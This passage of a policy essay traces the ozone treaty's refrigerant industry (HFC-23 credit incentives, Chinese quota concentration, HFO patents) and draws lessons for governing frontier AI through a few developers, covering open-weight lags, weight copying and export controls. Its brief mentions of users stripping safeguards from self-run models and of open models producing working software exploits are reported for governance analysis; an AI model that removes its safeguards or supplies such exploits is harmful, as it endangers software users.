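An example with invented numbers shows why donors resisted paying for second conversions. A CFC maker can convert to HCFC-22 for $3 million now and convert again later for $8 million, or it can move straight to a lasting substitute for $10 million. If it must pay for everything itself, the direct route is $1 million cheaper. If it expects the Fund to cover the second conversion, the HCFC-22 route costs it only $3 million. A promise to fund second conversions would therefore encourage firms to choose HCFC-22, and donors would later have to pay to replace it.

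Withholding money also has a drawback, because owners who will receive nothing have good reason to oppose an earlier deadline. The plants already existed by 2007, so withholding money could no longer change the decision to build them and could only affect what companies expected from future agreements.

HFCs were the next chemicals to be phased down. In 2015 India proposed that the Fund compensate owners for profits lost by closing HFC plants, pay the full cost of converting others and cover their operating costs for at least five years. Under those terms, a company that had already received money for phasing out CFCs could have claimed again for its HFC plant.

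### HFC-23, a by-product worth more than the product

Making HCFC-22 also produces some HFC-23, because a few molecules take on an extra fluorine atom. HFC-23 has few uses, and for decades many plants released it into the air. According to the World Bank, a tonne of it warms the climate about as much over a century as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Plants can destroy the gas by burning it at high temperature.

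Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit scheme of the Kyoto climate treaty, a plant in a developing country could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that it kept out of the air, and sell the credits to buyers in industrialized countries. HFC-23 is such a potent greenhouse gas that burning a small amount of this waste earned many credits.

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and produces HFC-23 equal to 3 percent of that amount. It sells HCFC-22 for $2 per kilogram and credits for $5 each. These numbers are invented, except for the warming figure.

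| | Amount | Income |
|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 sold | 10,000 tonnes | $20 million |
| HFC-23 destroyed | 300 tonnes, or 4.44 million credits | $22.2 million |
| Extra credits if by-product rises to 4 percent | 1.48 million | $7.4 million |

The owner earns more from the waste than from the refrigerant, and would gain by making more HCFC-22 than customers need or by running the plant badly so that it produces more waste. The scheme's managers excluded new plants and capped the rate of by-product eligible for credits, which reduced these incentives. The effect on total output is hard to measure, because demand for air conditioners and PTFE was growing at the same time.

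When the credits ended, producers no longer had income to cover the cost of destroying HFC-23. The Chinese government then set up its own support for producers. According to the World Bank, the share of HFC-23 that Chinese plants released fell from 62.5 percent in 2013 to 2.2 percent in 2016.

Atmospheric measurements contradict reports of such large cuts. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022) compares the two, using estimates by the treaty's scientific panel and other researchers. Emissions reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, then a record, and about 17,200 tonnes in 2019, although reported production and destruction implied only 2,200 tonnes for 2019. The unexplained 15,000 tonnes had the warming effect of roughly 220 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

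The agency suggests that plants had not fully applied the promised controls, or that companies were making HCFC-22 without reporting it. Known plants could have caused all the excess emissions by venting much of their HFC-23. Industry used about 700,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 as feedstock in 2020. At a by-product rate of 3 percent, making that much would have generated about 21,000 tonnes of HFC-23, before counting the HCFC-22 made for refrigeration. Global figures cannot show which country the venting plants were in.

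The phase-out of HCFCs will not end this problem, because China does not cap production for feedstock and chemical companies need HCFC-22 to make PTFE and some newer refrigerants. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* reports that a circular in force since March 2026 covers by-products as well as intended production.

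### Has the industry concentrated again?

China had several dozen small CFC producers in the 1990s, but its HCFC-22 industry is now concentrated in a few large companies. Guosen estimates that Dongyue, Juhua and Meilan together hold 76 percent of the 2026 quota. Arkema, the French successor to Atochem, has about 6 percent and Sanmei about 5 percent. The Herfindahl index of concentration for the quotas is between 0.20 and 0.21, depending on how the remaining companies divide their share, whereas it would have been 0.027 for 37 CFC plants of equal size.

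The world figures below are estimates for comparison with the CFC industry of 1986. They assume that China's 90 percent share of HCFC supply also applies to HCFC-22.

| | CFCs, 1986 | HCFC-22 under the 2026 quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Largest country | United States, 29% | China, about 90% |
| Index by country | 0.14 | at least 0.81 |
| Largest company | DuPont, 20 to 25% | Dongyue, about 26% |
| Index by company | at most about 0.13 | about 0.17 |

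The upper limit for 1986 is based on one company per producing country outside the United States. On these estimates, production has become somewhat more concentrated by company than before the Protocol, and far more concentrated by country. However, the comparison excludes HCFC-22 used as feedstock, which is several times the amount the Chinese quota allows for other purposes. Companies that make HCFC-22 only to turn it into plastics do not need a share of that quota.

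HFC production is spread over more companies. According to Tang and Xing (2024), in *三代制冷剂配额落地，行业格局显著优化*, 34 companies shared China's first HFC quotas, which totalled about 746,000 tonnes. But the leading companies have large shares of particular chemicals. In 2025 Sanmei held 25 percent of the national quota for HFC-134a, 18 percent for HFC-125 and 12 percent for HFC-32. The Chinese broker 华福证券 (2024) describes concentration as extremely high for each of the main HFCs.

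China's HFC quotas depended on production in 2020–22, which gave companies a reason to expand beforehand. Chinese capacity for HFC-32 rose from about 310,000 tonnes in 2018 to 510,000 in 2022, when plants made only about 255,000 tonnes. Article 5 countries had a similar reason to raise CFC output in 1995–97, but there is little sign that they did. The evidence that companies responded to the incentive is stronger for HFC-32, because they were building capacity beyond market demand.

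From January 2022, two years before the quotas began, the government barred companies from building or expanding plants that make the main HFCs for controlled uses such as refrigerants and foam. This closed most of the industry to newcomers. A 2025 notice from 上海市生态环境局, Shanghai's environment bureau, applies the same ban to HFCs in general. Under the quota rules, companies can transfer quota for the same chemical to one another. They can also exchange one HFC's quota for another's, up to 30 percent, provided the total warming effect does not rise. Guosen expects this to favour companies with large quotas and many products, which can shift production to whatever is selling best.

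These rules have made refrigerants very profitable, even though China does not have to cut HFCs until 2029. Sanmei's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its annual report, gives average price rises for 2025 of 51 percent for HFC-134a and 63 percent for HFC-32. A broker's note, *核心产品均价持续走高，产业链向高附加值产品延申* (2026), puts the company's gross margin at 56 percent on refrigerants and 5 percent on hydrogen fluoride. Sanmei makes both, but only refrigerants need a quota, so scarcity explains the high margin better than cheap ingredients or superior technology.

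In 2025, at the end of China's phase-out of the foaming agent HCFC-141b, Sanmei was the only company in the country that still had permission to make it for controlled uses. The government banned such production from January 2026. Sanmei still made 4,354 tonnes of foaming agents in the first half of 2026 but sold only 451, and said that it used part of its output as raw material for other products.

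Prices can fall despite quotas if demand shrinks faster than the quotas do. HCFC-22 is now used mainly to repair old air conditioners. Its price dropped from an average of 34,100 yuan per tonne in the third quarter of 2025 to between 15,000 and 18,000 in October, as companies tried to sell what they had left.

### HFOs and the return of patents

The newest refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which makes them break down quickly in the air. The main one, HFO-1234yf, has less warming effect than an equal mass of carbon dioxide and has replaced HFC-134a in many cars. European rules that limited the warming effect of car refrigerants created an early market for it, and DuPont expected seven million cars to contain it by the end of 2015.

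Patents are a greater obstacle for HFO-1234yf than they were for HFC-134a, because they cover its uses as well as its manufacture. A company can often get round a patent on one manufacturing process by inventing another. But if someone else holds the patent on using the chemical in car air conditioners, the company's customers would still need permission. Honeywell obtained American patents of this kind, and rivals challenged its European one. In India, Honeywell had 17 published applications for making HFO-1234yf by 2016 and four granted patents. It filed them between 2008 and 2015, so a twenty-year term would end between 2028 and 2035.

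Established producers have nevertheless used Chinese plants from the beginning. By 2015 Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants, was making HFO-1234yf with a Chinese partner, 3F Zhonghao, and Arkema planned to make it at Changshu. Honeywell arranged production in the United States and Japan. HFO production reached China almost at once, whereas Article 5 producers started making HFC-134a about fifteen years after Western companies had opened their first plants at home. Western companies kept much of the control over HFO production in China.

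Chinese and Indian companies have several ways to catch up. Navin Fluorine signed a licensing and supply agreement with Honeywell, while SRF planned a pilot plant using its own process. By 2015, a Chinese university and a research institute in Xi'an had also filed patents on making HFO-1234yf. Progress since then has been slow. In the broker's report *制冷剂行业深度*, Wang (2024) still expected patents, cost and safety concerns to keep HFOs from replacing HFCs soon. In 2026, the financial news site gmt8press listed a new HFO project at Changshu 3F and a pilot project at Sanmei that was awaiting approval.

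Refrigerants not covered by these patents limit what HFO makers can charge. Over 95 percent of refrigerators and freezers made in China use isobutane, a hydrocarbon that anyone can sell, according to China Appliance, CHEAA's magazine. From 2029 China will ban manufacturers from making appliances for its home market that use HFCs with more than 750 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. HFC-32 has 675 times the effect, so air-conditioner makers can keep using it. Nine Chinese companies were already making HFC-32 in 2015, when Daikin, a Japanese producer, offered free use of 93 patents on equipment that contains it.

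## What the ozone record implies for governing AI through a few developers

Companies in China and India made a small share of the world's CFCs in 1986 and later became leading producers of the chemicals that replaced them. Their rise bears on a common proposal for controlling the risks of AI, which is to regulate the few companies that build the most capable systems. The proposal depends on three claims:

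1. A few companies build the most capable AI.
2. Rules on those companies therefore cover most of the risk.
3. The same few companies will stay ahead for long enough that the rules can work.

China became the largest producer of ozone-depleting substances within a decade of 1986. In that year, someone could have argued for controlling CFCs through a few producers, as one might now argue for governing AI through a few developers. World production still collapsed, because the Montreal Protocol's limits eventually applied to the new producers too.

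### Arguments for and against the comparison

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes national moratoria on advanced AI that would lead to a treaty and an international consortium. It cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, because governments agreed to phase out a dangerous product and industry moved to a safer one. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post, attributes most of the Protocol's success to the Multilateral Fund.

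*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. AI development moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

A blunter exchange began on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, when Tom Dlal praised the Protocol on its anniversary. One commenter replied that ozone was a poor guide to AI because it was an exceptionally easy problem, with a concentrated industry, very few plants and simple substitutes. Someone answered that AI was concentrated too, since a handful of laboratories, all in one country, had frontier models (the most capable of their time), and that governments could fairly easily pause them for a while.

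The CFC record supports parts of both comments. Production was concentrated in 1986, but China alone later had several dozen producers, and HFC-134a needed new plants and a harder process. The reply was right that AI is concentrated, at least in hardware. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of world AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Those shares give a Herfindahl index of about 0.59 by country, compared with 0.14 for CFC production in 1986.

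### How long a lead lasts

Customers use a closed model over the internet while its developer keeps control of it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. The time open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones therefore roughly measures how long the leading companies' advantage lasts.

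Epoch AI, a research group, measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmark tests. Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking and related skills. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also covers software engineering, science and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result.

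*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. The two newest estimates are in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on a test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
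| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
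| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen. But evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poor set-up can make a model look worse than it is.

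Results also vary by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best American models in one coding comparison. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers are guarding against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Raschka's later figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show the lag growing, although he may be measuring different skills.

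A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts that model about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but adds that "the months are denser now". If the best closed model gains 10 points a year on some index and its rivals are nine months behind, the gap is 7.5 points. If progress doubles to 20 points a year and the lag falls to six months, the gap grows to 10 points.

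Even the longest of these lags is short by the standards of the chemical industry, where an Indian company opened its HFC-134a plant sixteen years after the first commercial plants. It is also short compared with lawmaking, since the Protocol's first limit took effect 22 months after governments signed it. A law aimed at the abilities of today's best models would probably take effect after open-weight developers had matched them. Rules that apply to each new frontier model would be more effective, because they would cover the most capable systems before anyone else could copy their abilities.

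### Concentration at the frontier and the spread of a fixed capability

Fewer companies may be able to build the best model even as more become able to match a particular older one. To illustrate with invented numbers, the cost of training the best model could triple each year while the cost of matching any given model halves.

| | Today | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most capable model | $1 billion | $27 billion |
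| Companies able to pay for it | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of matching today's best model | $1 billion | $125 million |
| Companies able to pay for that | 5 | 50 |

If the danger came from an ability that today's best model already has, ten times as many companies could now supply it. A government that counted only the companies at the frontier would miss this increase and conclude that AI had become easier to control.

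Epoch's data show how quickly the computing needed for a given ability can fall. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, took less than a quarter as many operations and scores 141. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, was trained with less than a tenth of GPT-5's computation and scores within two points of it, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. These estimates leave out research and failed experiments, so they understate the computing a newcomer needs.

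Models have also become cheaper to use. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

The evidence that costs will keep the number of frontier developers small is more speculative. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money first, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. That could lengthen the leaders' advantage in new models, but it would not remove the models already in circulation. New entrants also come from outside China. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral has released the weights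 of its Large 4 model.

Similarly, Western companies kept much of the control over the newest refrigerant, HFO-1234yf, while Chinese producers came to dominate the older HCFC-22.

### A tonne of CFC cannot be copied

Anyone who has a model's weights file can copy it at almost no cost. This is the most important difference between AI and CFC production, and it undermines the claim that rules on a few companies cover most of the risk.

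If a treaty covers 95 percent of CFC production, the other producers can cause only a small part of the damage unless they build more plants. Customers need new supplies each year, so a regulator who closes a plant cuts off its buyers. By contrast, one AI developer outside the rules can publish a model once and supply everyone who wants it. AISI notes that developers of open-weight models permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

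Suppose ten developers outside the rules can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

Extending the rules to half of these developers lowers the chance only to 41 percent, whereas halving the uncovered CFC production would have halved its damage. The share of developers or computing power under regulation therefore seems to be a poor measure of how much risk the rules prevent, at least for abilities that open-weight developers can match.

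Closed models leave more room for correction than open-weight models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that the company had to disable it. Nobody could have disabled the model if thousands of people had downloaded its weights. Users who run a model themselves can also remove its built-in safeguards. CAISI found that even an unaltered GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that involved developing software exploits.

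Copies of an AI model can outlast its developer, just as CFC-11 remained in old foam after its producers had closed. But the CFC-11 in foam shrinks as it leaks, while the number of copies of a model can grow.

The leading companies still hold the most dangerous abilities for a time. On CAISI's main exploit test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before others have the same abilities. Rules on a few companies can protect that period but cannot make it permanent.

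### Comparing the instruments

American export controls on advanced chips resemble the Protocol's trade restrictions, since both deny outsiders something they want. But a country could escape the Protocol's restrictions by joining the treaty or proving it met the limits. A Chinese AI company does not regain access to chips by adopting safety rules, so the controls can slow it down without giving it a reason to cooperate. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) allegedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips, while DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei chips. Chinese CFC producers likewise replaced imports with their own output. A closer equivalent of the Protocol would offer chips to any country that accepted and followed agreed limits.

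Closure payments would be much more expensive in AI than they were for CFCs. The Multilateral Fund set aside $150 million to close China's entire CFC industry. According to CAISI, Z.ai alone had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. CFC makers were giving up a business that the treaty would soon have ended, whereas Z.ai's investors expect enormous growth. Paying an AI company to close would also achieve less than paying a CFC maker to scrap a reactor, because the company's staff could work elsewhere and its published models would remain in use. Compensation could still help countries that agree not to build frontier models, perhaps in the form of access to other countries' systems.

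No one has found a safe substitute for advanced AI comparable to HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12. A refrigerator needs a liquid that evaporates, but that liquid does not have to destroy ozone. In AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one may be the same. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself from a cyberattack.

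*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses systems with mathematically proven safety properties as one possible condition for relaxing a limit, but leaves open the question of when AI is safe enough. A permanent limit on AI would give up benefits that no substitute provides, so the terms for relaxing it matter more than they did for CFCs.

Atmospheric monitoring exposed the illegal CFC-11, but AI has no close equivalent because training a model releases nothing comparable into a shared environment. Open-weight models are easy to examine once they are public, and both AISI and CAISI have tested them, but by then it is too late to prevent their spread.

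Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the most capable models are often unreleased, so other governments cannot examine them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. That would require companies to let the auditors in, as Chinese CFC producers had to.

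Chips are the nearest counterpart to carbon tetrachloride, the feedstock for CFC-11. A data centre's chips limit what it can have trained, just as a plant's purchases of carbon tetrachloride limit how much CFC-11 it can have made. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 2,000 of them could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in 12 weeks. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about 23,000 chips over the same period, and that many would be much easier to find.

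The comparison fails in two ways. A molecule of carbon tetrachloride makes at most one molecule of CFC-11, but a chip can train one model after another and spend the rest of its time on harmless work. Chemistry also fixes how much carbon tetrachloride a tonne of CFC-11 requires, while better methods and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Finke therefore expects AI to keep improving under a limit on training computation. Distillation weakens the limit further, because it lets a developer benefit from computation that another company paid for.

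New capacity can also be built quickly. According to Finke, the fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build. Finke recommends that any country wanting to leave an agreement give four months' notice, which would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

### Who the current rules reach

The main American initiative covers almost exactly the companies the argument concerns. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, the Associated Press reported. The accord places no duties on Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral, or on Amazon, whose Ergo model is in Raschka's comparison. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. According to The Next Web, it reportedly does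 not yet cover open models.

Illinois' SB 315 applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. Z.ai had about a fifth of that revenue in 2025. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace would pass the threshold in 2028. A company can evidently build one of the best open-weight models several years before its revenue is high enough for such a law to apply.

The European Union's AI Act reaches further, because its duties for general-purpose models also apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. Its strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took between 42 and 58 percent of that amount each, so the threshold alone would not have covered them. The European Commission can also designate models below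 the threshold as posing systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may exceed it.

China and the United States have the most computing capacity, so an agreement between them could cover most of the companies that the American accord leaves out. CBS News reported in September 2026 that their presidents had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. A channel lets governments warn each other about incidents but does not limit what developers may build or publish.

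### Could early rules set terms for later entrants?

Defenders of rules that cover only a few companies can reply that the first rules need not cover everyone, because they can establish tests, audits and definitions that later entrants have to accept. The Korea Times article proposes such a path, from voluntary pledges between laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body. It says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies already set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, though they have no common benchmark.

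There is some evidence that newcomers will show restraint. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk. The delay was temporary, and it does not show that American rules or customs influenced the company. By October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Later that month, Epoch researchers used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

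China and India joined the ozone treaty even though other countries had largely written its definitions, accounts and trade rules, but they waited until existing members had agreed to pay their costs. The 1987 text also gave developing countries a separate schedule. An accord among six named AI companies has no similar provision for a seventh, and a Chinese developer has little reason to accept terms that American companies negotiated with their own government.

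Rules that apply to any model above a set level of ability would not have to be renegotiated for each company, but they would need regular revision. South Korea crossed the Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person within a few years, and its obligations changed as a result. The computing power and revenue needed to build a dangerous model may fall just as fast, so a threshold based on either could soon exempt the developers it was meant to cover.
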